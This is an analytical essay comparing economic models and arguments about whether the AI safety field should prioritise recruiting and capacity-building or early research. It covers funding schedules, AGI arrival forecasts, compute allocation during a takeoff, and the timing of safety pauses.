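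If a movement's final size is fixed, recruiting can only help it reach that size sooner. Changing how people see the movement may raise its final size, and if it can, a careless campaign can do lasting damage. Cotton-Barratt thought movements should put publicity before advocacy if any of these conditions held: the maximum size cannot change, nearly everyone joins once they know enough, inclination is very hard to shift, or early direct work is much more valuable than later work. The last condition would hold for AI safety if arrival were close. But he also advised movements to avoid controversy where people copy the attitudes of those around them or where the work needs political agreement, as AI policy does.

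He judged that people in effective altruism should perhaps choose activities more for their effects on growth than for their direct effects. He called his numerical estimates rough, but said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A commenter who had read a draft would not have been surprised by an error that large, and doubted that the movement could become very large. This matters because the gain from an early recruit is proportional to the movement's final size. If the movement in the example levelled off at 1,000 members, the first recruits would add 50 person-years each.

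### Money, members and the long run

Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out money, which a movement can invest while it waits or spend on recruiting. Sempere's 2020 paper included it, as well as members who earn money to give away. Philip Trammell mentored the project and later revised the model with him. The 2020 version has two state variables, the movement's capital K and its membership N. In slightly simplified notation, they change as follows:

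K′ = rK − a − b + wN(1 − u − v)

N′ = −dN + B(b^λ × (vN)^(1 − λ))^θ

Here a denotes spending on direct work and b denotes spending on recruitment. A share u of the members does direct work, a share v recruits, and each of the others donates w a year from their earnings. Investment returns and donations therefore increase capital, and spending reduces it.

In the membership equation, a proportion d of members leaves each year. The number who join depends on the number of recruiters and their budget, where λ sets the relative importance of the two and B is the ease of recruiting. Sempere set λ at 0.5 and θ at 0.44. Because θ is less than one, returns diminish, and doubling both recruiters and budget brings in only about 36% more new members. He let w rise by 3% a year and B by 1%.

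The odd long-run result in the previous section, in which direct workers become a vanishing fraction of direct workers and recruiters combined, arises because direct spending grows more slowly than wages and membership combined. In the best plan, each direct worker's budget rises in line with wages, so the share of members doing direct work changes at the growth rate of direct spending minus the growth rates of wages and membership. In one of Sempere's two examples, this is 5.14% minus 3% minus 2.96%, a decline of about 0.8% a year, so the share halves roughly every 85 years. In the other, where the benefits of additional direct work diminish less steeply, the share declines by 0.02% a year and takes about 3,500 years to halve.

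In Sempere's simulations, which use the slower decline, nearly all members begin by earning money, because investments grow faster than wages, and the movement shrinks a little at first. The share doing direct work then climbs to about 40% within the first thousand years and slowly falls as members go back to earning. After 10,000 years, direct workers still outnumber recruiters. The simulations are poor support for growing the field first, because members spend the early years saving money.

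The result about shares is also absent from the latest version. Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, found that total membership levels off and that the shares of members doing direct work and recruiting settle at constant values. But unless the budgets for recruitment and direct work happen to grow at the same rate, nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. If it goes to recruitment, they call the outcome "Ponzi-esque".

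In the comments, Sempere explained that membership levels off because of the assumed returns to recruiting. If 5% of members leave each year and N members can recruit at most the square root of N new ones, whatever their budget, a movement of 100 can recruit ten people a year and loses five. At 400 members, it can recruit 20 and loses 20, so it stops growing. If more money could always bring in more people, membership could rise forever and recruiting would look better. Sempere said that deciding between these cases would require evidence on how real movements recruit.

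Neither version contains an arrival date for AI. The 2021 model includes the risk of catastrophe in a constant discount rate, along with the risk of losing money or values, and members' work cannot lower that rate. Sempere and Trammell identified this as a gap and noted that the model also leaves out research that makes later work more productive. Filling either gap would give some early direct work a value that the model currently leaves out.

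The omission also limits where the results apply. They hold for a "patient" movement, one whose discount rate is less than the return on capital minus an adjustment for rising productivity. With the values in Sempere's 2020 examples, the limit is about 3% a year. A planner who adds the hazard of AI arrival to the discount rate will exceed this limit on any forecast that puts AI within a few decades. At a constant hazard of 3%, there is only about a 5% chance that AI will not have arrived within a century, and the simulated peak in the direct-work share comes more than a century out. The model is useful for showing how money, departures and recruiting interact, but an AI safety funder cannot use it to decide when to stop recruiting.

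In a comment on Sempere and Trammell's post, Michael Dickens pointed out that money also leaves movements when donors lose interest or institutions change their aims. Trammell agreed that this amounts to a lower return on capital, which makes a real movement more likely to count as impatient.

Dickens's own spending model, described earlier, does include an AGI date. In a comment on the essay that presented it, he applied the model to labour. He assumed that the field has 1% of the labour capacity it needs, capacity-building returns 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into capacity-building until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour into direct research. He then changed the model so that researchers stayed available from one decade to the next, apart from a 3% annual loss. The best plan still put all labour into capacity-building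 for the first three decades, then about 30% into research each decade until 2080 and almost none afterwards.

At 20% a year, a field with 1% of what it needs takes about 25 years to reach the full amount, which helps explain such an extreme plan. Research by a field that small can hardly succeed in the model, so the best plan does nothing to prepare for an early arrival. But half the probability lies before 2050, and in all of those cases the field would have done no research. Dickens was not confident that he had modelled labour correctly. If the field already had a third of what it needed, the same growth would close the gap in about six years, and three decades without research would be hard to justify.

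### The case for field-building in 2026

Asya Bergal, who makes grants for capacity-building at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), restated the case in March 2026 with evidence from people's careers. She starts by comparing direct work with spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do it. If the friend then spends a career on the work, the persuader has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. The argument holds only if persuasion works reliably and takes little time from other valuable work.

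In 2020 and 2023, Bergal's team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named university groups, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Bergal takes this as evidence that inexpensive programmes can change people's careers.

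The survey is good evidence that the programmes reached people who now do this work, but weaker evidence about what another year of recruiting would add. It did not cover the many participants who went on to something else, and respondents can't know what they would otherwise have done. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at the same funder, credited a grant and a fellowship with starting his career. He thought he would probably have entered the field anyway, but they made him useful much sooner. A programme that brings someone in two years early adds two years of work, not a whole career, although two years would be a large part of what anyone could contribute if AI were five years away.

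Besides asking for more money, Bergal believes that many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, did not know how many of those people could do this, but thought anyone who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the field neglects capacity-building and wanted researchers to spend more of their time on it. That would take less time away from research than having people switch to capacity-building full-time, and it would use the people best placed to mentor.

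One objection is that AI may arrive before the recruits are ready. A reader who expects AI to outdo top human experts around 2028 guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. He would already be cutting back the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal replied that this is somewhat of a concern for programmes aimed at high-school students. But she has seen many other people, including some university students, go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year, so she thinks most capacity-building still looks very good even if AI comes very soon.

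Her answer deals with delay, but the number of recruits also matters. Suppose AI will arrive in two years and a newcomer needs one year to become useful, which leaves one year to contribute. A field-builder who brings in fewer than one such person per year of effort would do better to work on the problem directly. With ten years left, one newcomer per nine years of effort would be enough to break even. Bergal's claim about very short timelines therefore holds only if field-builders are far more productive than the 20% growth in the earlier examples implies. A well-placed university organiser may be that productive, but the survey does not measure this.

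Another reader replied that newcomers do not have to outperform AI at research, because most of the field's value comes from helping people understand what is happening and what they could do about it. On this view, policy and communications recruits stay useful for longer than researchers. A separate argument for starting now was that employees of the AI company Anthropic may soon donate a great deal of money to AI safety. If so, good people and projects to fund would become scarcer than money, and both take time to develop.

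### Postponing direct work, or postponing growth

A growth-first plan can turn into permanent recruiting, a trap Sempere compared to a Satan's apple. Even if a rising hazard or slowing growth sets a definite date for switching to other work, someone has to notice when it arrives and move people who have built careers in recruiting.

Ord wanted more course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. His schedule put the change at around 2024. Two years later, Bergal was asking people to move in the opposite direction, from research into capacity-building.

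The trap could explain this, or the field may have grown less than Ord hoped and still have easy gains to make. When the Effective Altruism Forum recirculated his essay twelve years after he wrote it, one commenter favoured the second explanation, saying that the movement still lacked the talent and power that large problems demand, and that people had repeatedly drawn energy away from promising sources of growth. Bergal now favours direct work somewhat more than she did. In 2021, when she divided her time between technical research grants and capacity-building grants, she thought capacity-building was several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She now finds the opportunities in technical research significantly better than they were then, though she still considers capacity-building underrated.

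*Movement building and investing to give later* argues that many people can come to care about the long-term future only through slow contact with others who already do, and that no later budget can convert them. A patient investor who lets money compound now, planning to pay for recruits later, would therefore miss these people. If money can buy recruits today but not in the future, funders should pay for growth now. The essay illustrates this with a simple model in which the goal is to have as many committed people as possible at one critical date. Trammell thought the model demonstrated the point, although he would have used control theory.

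The same reasoning applies to mentors, because an experienced supervisor in year ten has usually joined years before. A funder who saved the money until year ten could not hire people whom nobody had trained. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* argues that, for a community as a whole, most of what donors call spending is really investment, because it pays for careers, books, research and community-building that should bring in more resources later. Patience is therefore a reason to fund growth early as well as to save.

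### Recruits who leave or lower the standard

Ord warned that fast growth could drown out a movement's best thinking, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. Members leaving would by itself remove much of the benefit. Ord's figure of a hundred hours comes from a case where the movement grows about 22% a year for 25 years. If 5% of members leave each year, the rate Sempere assumed in his simulations, the hundred hours fall to about 32.

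Dilution can do more damage than departures, depending on what the new members cannot do. If half the recruits never do useful research but can still recruit and train others well, the hundred hours fall to 50. If that half also cannot recruit or train anyone, the growth rate is halved and the hundred hours fall to about six. A growth-first plan should therefore be most selective about the people who will train the next group, even if this slows growth for a time.

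Some recruits may make the problem worse, because programmes that teach people about AI risk also prepare them for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. In the discussion of Bergal's argument, someone from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, reported that its former participants hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Someone else in the discussion argued that safety would gain even if recruits split equally between the two fields, because it is the smaller one. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

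Ratios like these give everyone in capabilities work equal weight. A critic replied that, loosely speaking, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also resulted from early efforts to build a community around AI risk. If so, a handful of people may have sped up AI more than thousands of ordinary recruits could offset. Bergal doubts that the world lost much useful time to this acceleration, and thinks that without the movement people would be facing the same risks with less understanding. She also expects any such effect to be much smaller from now on, because AI already attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere. Her prediction is easier to accept than her view of the past, which depends on how fast AI would have advanced without those companies.

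### Research that attracts people

Ord accepted that a field has little to show potential members if it only recruits. He allowed for early research that helps establish whether a risk is credible, gives the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. He regarded this research as a means to course setting and growth, so he saw no conflict with his overall plan.

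Cotton-Barratt gave direct work a larger role, because it shows that members believe in what they are doing and that there is something useful to do. AI safety had no track record when he wrote, and he thought that in such areas direct work aimed at demonstrating credible options might be one of the most effective ways to build a movement.

Sempere and Trammell's model has no link from direct work to recruitment. In the comments, Daniel Eth suggested adding one, since people are more likely to join AI safety if the field seems to be making real headway. Trammell agreed that this could be important. He imagined prospective members starting with a guess about a movement's effectiveness and revising it based on the movement's record. Sempere doubted that doing twice as much good would impress them much more. Eth replied that a striking success, such as a cure for malaria, would impress people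 in a way that failed attempts would not.

If Sempere and Eth are both right, a young field needs a few convincing results early on, and a large volume of research would add little to its appeal. Most early effort could still go into growth, but the first research projects would have to produce clear results within a few years to show newcomers that the problem is tractable, even if slower work would be more useful when AI arrives.

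## The case for doing research early

People who favour early research point out that a field that spends its early years recruiting will have little to offer if AI arrives during those years. A lasting result obtained now will help whenever AI arrives, while one planned for later may come too late.

In the invented six-year forecast, a lasting result from year 1 comes in time for 90% of possible arrivals. If the same researchers wait until year 6 to do the project, they finish in time in only 15% of cases. Waiting would be better only if the later field could do six times as much of this research. With continuous compounding, a field growing at 20% a year would be about 2.7 times its present size after five years, and it would need to grow about 36% a year to reach six times. The required multiple is smaller if AI is likely to arrive later than in this forecast.

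### Buying research and influence before AGI arrives

Cook and Corlouer built their main model to find out how quickly a funder should buy such results. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research covers whatever would help people make AGI safe if they had full control over it. Influence is the control they actually have over its development, for example through personal contacts or legislation.

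With their best-guess inputs, the fund M, the stock of research R and the stock of influence I change as follows:

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here r is the return on the fund, and x and y are the annual spending on research and influence. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns, and doubling the influence budget buys only 15% more influence. The factor I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for people who already have some. The factor c(t) represents competition from others who want to shape AI. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much. Rising prices are a reason to buy influence early, even though it fades quickly.

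Research and influence together determine preparedness, B. If AGI arrives when preparedness is B, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(B − B₀)))

This is the S-shaped payoff described earlier. B₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance, where the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The funder chooses the plan that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

over all possible arrival dates. The last factor is a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work irrelevant.

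Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three arrival forecasts and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The curve is flatter in the harder cases. The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in parentheses show how much the best plan improves the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

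| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5% (+2%) |

The last two rates in the hard column are approximate, since Cook and Corlouer give several values for them, between 5% and 9%. At every level of difficulty, an earlier median date for AGI means faster spending, and all nine rates exceed the 3% or less that they thought funders were spending. The improvement from following the right schedule varies more. It is large for a funder who expects AGI around 2030 and thinks the problem is of medium difficulty, but almost nothing for one who expects AGI around 2050 and thinks the problem is hard.

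These results favour spending money early over saving it. They are weaker evidence for putting research before field-building, because the model's stock of research includes skilled researchers as well as technical knowledge. Cook and Corlouer also counted community-building as a form of influence. A funder who followed the 35% recommendation might therefore spend much of the money on training people. The model has no limit on how many people the field can train in a year.

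### Inputs from 2022

The model's inputs reflect funding in 2022. Cook assumed a starting fund of \$4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and slowing towards 8.5%. He based the starting sum on an estimate that \$32.3 billion was committed to effective altruism, and assigned roughly 15% of it to AI risk. More than half of that total, \$17 billion, was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published the model.

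Without that fortune, the same method gives a starting fund a little over half as large. Cook and Corlouer found that halving the money lowers the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. When they assumed the fund would grow at 5% or 10%, the best spending rate was lower, though still above what they thought funders were spending.

Their forecasts also date from 2022, when the shortest case they ran, a median of 2030, was eight years away. Someone who now shares the 2027 forecast of Lifland and colleagues faces a much nearer date than any in the table. The pattern in the table suggests even faster spending, but funders can only do that if they find enough good projects. Cook and Corlouer noted that grantmakers already had too few projects and too little time to vet them. The model assumes that returns diminish at the same rate throughout, so it doesn't capture the benefit of first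 building up the capacity to find and vet projects.

Cook later ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random many times to look for a plan that does well on average. Among plans with a fixed spending rate, the best spent 4–6% of capital a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. These rates are well below most of those in the table. A fixed rate has to suit the decades after the most likely arrival dates as well as the years before them, and a plan for many possible worlds cannot be tailored to the one in which AGI is both near and hard to make safe.

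The simulation used few samples and split the money evenly between research and influence. It also included the fire alarm and the last-minute spending that follows it, and Cook thought the rates would probably be higher without it. For a funder who is unsure about most of the inputs, 8% is a more reasonable reading of the model than 35%.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's largest omission was research by people outside the funder's control, especially if AGI is far away. If universities and companies do a great deal of safety research anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters, but if they do very little, leaving out their work makes little difference to the model.

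### When distance from success is a reason to save

The S-shaped curve can reverse the advice. Suppose a funder can buy 10 units of lasting preparedness now, or invest the money and buy 20 units in ten years. AI is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 15, and each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The table shows the average chance of success for three funders who differ only in how much preparedness they still need for a 50% chance of success.

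| Preparedness still needed for an even chance | Spend everything now | Save everything for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 69% | 52% |
| 18 units | 4% | 35% |
| 40 units | less than 0.001% | 0.02% |

The funder who needs 8 units can pass the steep part of the curve by spending now, which gives a good chance of success in both year 5 and year 15. Saving would make success almost certain in year 15 but leave only a 4% chance in year 5. For the funder who needs 18 units, spending now stops short of the steep part and leaves a poor chance at both dates. This funder should save, giving up on year 5 for a 69% chance in year 15. The funder who needs 40 units will almost certainly fail either way.

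Cook and Corlouer's results follow the same logic. With ten times the money, their funder spends at a much higher rate to reach the steep part of the curve, while with a tenth of the money it saves to reach that part later. If no affordable amount of work would reach the steep part this century, they recommend spending at a steadier rate.

Distance from success does not determine the spending rate on its own. On the inputs used, a funder in the hard case needs about twelve times as much additional preparedness for an even chance of success as one in the easy case. Yet the hard case has the lowest spending rate when the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050 and the highest when it is 2030, probably because so few of the likely arrival dates then leave time to save.

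Some people who expect AGI soon would still save their money because they think nothing they do will help much unless AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer's model supports this bet only in a few cases. The chance of success must be low now (0.1% in their example) but rise steeply with more work, and the funder must be able to afford that work within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

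Even with a median arrival date of 2050, a high rate now may still be best in their model if research cannot replace influence and influence either fades quickly or is becoming more expensive. They wanted more people to look into this case because the chance to act on it disappears over time.

Cook and Corlouer found that two other changes to their inputs also raised the best early spending rate. One made research more expensive as the field learned more, which might happen if progress came to depend on a few problems that few people could solve. The other made it cheaper, as it would be if earlier results let more people work in parallel. They had not expected rising research costs to favour earlier spending and planned to study this further. That result fits Ord's concern that research with many successive stages cannot be rushed at the end.

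In the model, success improves by 36% if funders have six months' warning of AGI and can spend a tenth of their money in that time. The prospect of this last-minute effort also makes it best to spend more beforehand, possibly because, on Cook's inputs, doubling the research done before the warning makes research during the warning period about 23% more productive.

### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

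In Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. It reaches 5% only when the median date for AGI is a decade away, and it drops to 1–2% if the decade passes without AGI. With a median a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Cook and Corlouer recommended 25–35% a year for a median eight years away, which is too close to Dickens's decade for the difference in forecasts to explain the gap.

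The main cause is the value of leftover money after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success, so any money left over is wasted. Dickens's donors want to spend what remains on other good things once AGI is safe, and success in his model is worth the logarithm of their remaining capital. Extinction is worth zero, and so is safe AGI if the donors have only one unit of money left, because the logarithm of one is zero. No sensible plan in such a model would come close to spending everything on safety.

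The strength of this effect depends on the unit in which the model counts money, which has nothing to do with AI. Suppose donors start with \$1,000 million and spend half of it. The value of success falls by 10% if the model counts in millions of dollars, but by about 3% if it counts in dollars. A rate that depends on this unit is hard to use as advice, although the direction of the effect is clear.

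An earlier version of Dickens's model gave no value to leftover money and minimised the chance of extinction. The resulting schedule used a much larger share of the budget each decade, and under some conditions it used the whole budget at a certain point. Dickens changed the objective because he thought it made the question trivial. If donors can spend their money only on AI safety, he reasoned, then of course they should spend a lot on it.

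Different growth assumptions also explain some of the gap. Dickens's donors invest unspent money in the market, while Cook and Corlouer's fund starts out growing at 20% a year, so it can spend that much without shrinking. Dickens's donors also make only one decision per decade, which keeps the problem solvable but hides any burst of spending within a decade. His annual rates are a tenth of the decade's total, so 5% a year means spending half the fund in ten years.

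Other assumptions in Dickens's model affect when spending starts. The amount of research needed is uncertain and follows a log-normal distribution, so going from half the median to the median adds as much to the chance of success as going from the median to twice the median. Donors in the model can also turn any sum of money into research instantly. They therefore lose nothing by waiting for the decade in which AGI becomes likely, and the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely. Dickens acknowledged that real research takes time and people, and allowing for that would move some of the spending earlier.

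Which model fits depends on the funder. A fund that can be spent only on AI safety has no use for leftover money, so Cook and Corlouer's objective suits it better. A funder who also cares about global poverty or animal welfare may want money left over, but must then judge whether money will still matter after AGI. Dickens thought AGI might change the economy so much that money would no longer matter.

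The two models differ less on what funders should have done at the time. In the comments on his essay, Dickens gave a more than 50% chance that the best spending rate was higher than the actual one. He meant all spending aimed at the long-term future, which he expected to rise anyway as organisations became able to use more money and donors could sell more of their holdings.

### Early research during a fast takeoff

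The models by Cook and Corlouer and by Dickens both cover decades of spending. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies a similar argument to an 18-month "takeoff period" in a model of one leading AI company. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

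Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger by the same proportion. In the baseline, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes about 8% of the remaining danger, and the knowledge never goes out of date. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. The table shows the best plans when all the extra safety compute comes from customers, so AI becomes more capable at the usual pace.

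| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Up to eleven changes | over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

All the plans except the first cost customers the same. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8% share accounts for about 17 points of the fall from 75% to 51%, and doing the research earlier accounts for nearly 7.

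The 75% figure and 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan presents the results as what those judgments imply, not as estimates of the real danger. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the best front-loaded plan reduces it to 14%.

Proposition 4 of the paper explains why the timing matters. As in the peak rule, the best plan leaves nothing to gain from moving the last unit, here a unit of compute moved between safety and customers. Let s be safety's share of compute and i the customers' share. Following this condition over time gives

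growth rate of s/i = 2σ′/σ − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μF′

Here σ is the productivity of safety research, λ is the current hazard, and A is the total hazard remaining before the takeoff ends. G is the growth rate of compute, and r is the discount rate. F′ is the pace at which AI becomes more capable, and μ measures how much this improves the service customers receive.

The term −2λ/A appears because knowledge can protect only against future danger, which shrinks from almost all of the total early in the takeoff to very little near the end. The terms −G and −μF′ appear because a given share of compute serves customers better once the company has more compute and better models, so customers lose more if that share is taken from them later. Discounting has the opposite effect, but it is much weaker. When both shares can change, the ratio of safety to customer compute falls by at least 10% a month in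 the baseline.

The result holds only if both safety research and customer service have square-root returns, the limit on lost services binds, and neither share is at its upper or lower limit. Compute's growth rate must also be at least twice the discount rate, and the productivity of safety research must stay level or rise slowly. If that productivity grew exponentially with AI's capabilities, it would have to more than triple over the takeoff to reverse the result.

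The growth term −G also depends on the assumption that learning reflects safety's share of compute rather than the absolute amount. If the part of safety research that uses compute also grew with the square root of total compute, the growth terms would cancel and there would be less reason to start early. If danger continued after the takeoff, the ratio would still fall, but more slowly.

Gan contrasts the result with economic growth models in which a society spends more of its resources on safety as it gets richer, because additional consumption matters less to it. The regulator in his model gives each unit of customer service the same weight at every date, so this effect is absent.

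"Front-loaded" here refers to safety's share of compute, not the amount it uses. In the plan with one change, safety keeps its 25.8% share until AI has covered 30% of the distance in capability, which takes about twelve of the 18 months. Total compute quadruples in that time, so the amount used for safety also quadruples, then drops by about four-fifths.

Gan's model doesn't include recruiting or training researchers. The company gets more safety research by moving compute, which it can do immediately. The front-loading result therefore supports doing research earlier rather than later, but not choosing research over mentoring. This distinction hardly matters in a takeoff this short, because under the switching rule, a field with 18 months left would have to grow at about 67% a year for training to be worth as much as direct work.

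### When to pause for safety research

A field can also run out of time because safety knowledge takes time to produce. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how long it would take to bring the monthly hazard below a limit close to one that the AI Futures Project proposed. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final AI system would be about 57 times the limit. Getting below the limit requires halving the hazard nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its compute into safety research. The research therefore takes at least 17 months, so the company cannot leave it to the end of an 18-month takeoff.

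Gan also asks when a company should schedule a twelve-month pause. During the pause it stops capability research and uses that compute for safety research. It then continues development at its original pace, a year late. For a short pause, the danger avoided per month is approximately

mA(t) − w(t)

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A(t) the total hazard still ahead, and w(t) the monthly hazard of running the current AI system while development stands still. At the start, m is about 0.19, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.26 from the total hazard. As the takeoff proceeds, A shrinks and w grows. After month 16.7, pausing does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead.

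This calculation assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at any time and that the resulting knowledge keeps its full value. Gan relaxed both assumptions. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75% in every row of the table.

| Research productivity by the end of the takeoff | Knowledge that lasts through the whole takeoff | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
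|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where stronger AI makes safety research more productive and half of the earliest knowledge would have faded. Higher productivity alone is not enough to make waiting matter, because knowledge from the start of the takeoff protects against all the danger, while later knowledge misses some of it. Even in the last row, the best pause begins before AI has covered a fifth of the distance in capability.

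If productivity is constant and all knowledge keeps its value, as in the first row, Gan's formula gives a 15% chance of catastrophe for a pause that starts immediately and 24% for one that starts in month 9.2. Waiting therefore raises the risk by about 9 percentage points in this case, while it lowers the risk by about 3 points under the last row's assumptions. A planner who thought these two cases equally likely should start at once.

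A legal limit on monthly hazard can force a later pause than this comparison recommends. Suppose the limit is 0.15, under the last row's assumptions. If the pause starts before month 13.5, too much of the knowledge it produces fades before the most dangerous systems appear, and the hazard exceeds the limit. A pause that starts after month 15.8 comes too late to keep the company within the limit. The best permitted pause starts at month 13.5 and leaves a 32% chance of catastrophe, compared with 27% without the limit. No twelve-month pause of this kind can meet the much stricter limit used in the 17-month calculation.

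Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI. Gan also cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If that trend continues, it is half of the case for waiting. Judging by the table, a planner who wants to postpone research also needs evidence that today's results will lose much of their value before stronger systems arrive.

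## The case for a late peak in effort

People who support a late peak think much safety work loses its value before stronger AI systems arrive. A safeguard built for one system is of little use once the company replaces that system, and a policymaker who owes the field a favour may be out of office when the favour would matter. Supporters of a late peak would therefore do little of this work until the years when stronger systems are most likely to arrive.

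### A stock that grows and work that fades

Cook and Corlouer put this view into equations in the appendix to their 2022 post, using an alternate model that Cook designed. In it, K is the field's capacity, which covers money, skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. C is the stock of short-lived work that would help if AGI arrived now.

K′ = r(t)K − x

C′ = c(t) × x^0.3 − 0.5C

Crunching at rate x uses up capacity and adds to C. The exponent of 0.3 is the one Cook chose for research in the main model. C loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, which leaves 61% after one year and 37% after two, though the post's wording on this rate is garbled.

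Capacity initially grows at 40% a year, slowing towards 20%. Cook chose high rates because the field's skills, connections and understanding of AI risk improve every year. He expected growth to slow because part of the capacity is money. The competition factor c(t) falls no lower than 0.5, compared with 0.02 in the main model, because nobody competes with the field over tasks such as adding safety features to current systems.

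The chance of success is an S-shaped function of C, and the planner has the same aim as in the main model. Cook set the difficulty by asking how likely success would be if the field spent half its capacity this year and AGI arrived at the end of the year. His answers were 50% in the easy case, 25% in the medium case and 10% in the hard case.

The best plan is to crunch 5–10% of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, but only up to about 3% a year if it is 2040 or 2050. In all nine combinations of forecast and difficulty, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely arrival date.

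These figures are far lower than the 5–35% a year that the main model recommends, partly because the two models measure different things. The main model counts a grant that trains researchers as spending, while the alternate model counts it as growth. A funder could pay out 15% of its money each year, mostly for training, while the field crunches only 3% of its capacity. Cook and Corlouer gave the main model more prominence partly because few funders could say which of their grants build capacity and which use it up.

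### Why crunching peaks after the most likely year

Under the peak rule, spending on work that loses its value immediately keeps rising until p(t) falls as fast as saved resources grow, which always happens after p(t) peaks. Cook and Corlouer explain their result the same way.

Under the forecasts behind the late peak, the field does not hold back until the danger has mostly passed. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum may have pictured such a delay when they asked whether the late peak was a reductio of the model. Cook and Corlouer described each forecast by two percentiles and fitted a log-normal curve to them. The table gives some features of those curves, measured from 2022.

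| Median arrival | Most likely year | Fastest annual fall in p(t) | Chance of arrival in the first three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2024 | 13% | 21% |
| 2040 | 2027 | 6% | 5% |
| 2050 | 2033 | 4% | 1% |

The mode of a log-normal curve comes well before its median. Under the 2040 forecast, a field whose effort peaked in 2030 would peak three years after the mode, with more than three-quarters of the probability of arrival still ahead. In Dickens's model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, spending also peaks after the mode, for the same reason.

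A plan whose effort peaks after the most likely arrival year can still do a lot of work in that year. One example uses the earlier bell-curve forecast, centred 15 years from now, with capacity growing at 20% a year and Cook's figures for diminishing returns and depreciation. If success rises in proportion to the work, crunching peaks in year 19 but has already reached about 70% of that peak by year 15.

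So the position of the peak relative to the mode is no reason to reject the model. Any forecast with a single mode gives the same result if the work loses its value quickly and the planner's resources are growing.

The objection is stronger against the growth rate. Even at its fastest, under the 2030 forecast, p(t) falls by 13% a year. The discount rate adds 2%, for a total of 15%, while capacity always grows by at least 20% a year. If success rose in proportion to the work, crunching would therefore keep increasing and never peak under any of the three forecasts.

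The rise in Cook's model probably ends because the S-shaped curve levels off once success is likely. If the field's present capacity counts as one unit and competition is left out, crunching a tenth of a unit every year eventually gives an even chance of success in the medium case, and crunching one unit a year gives about 95%. After 15 years of growth at 20%, the field has about 20 units, so one unit is only 5% of its capacity. Crunching more than that achieves little, so the planner can let the share fall.

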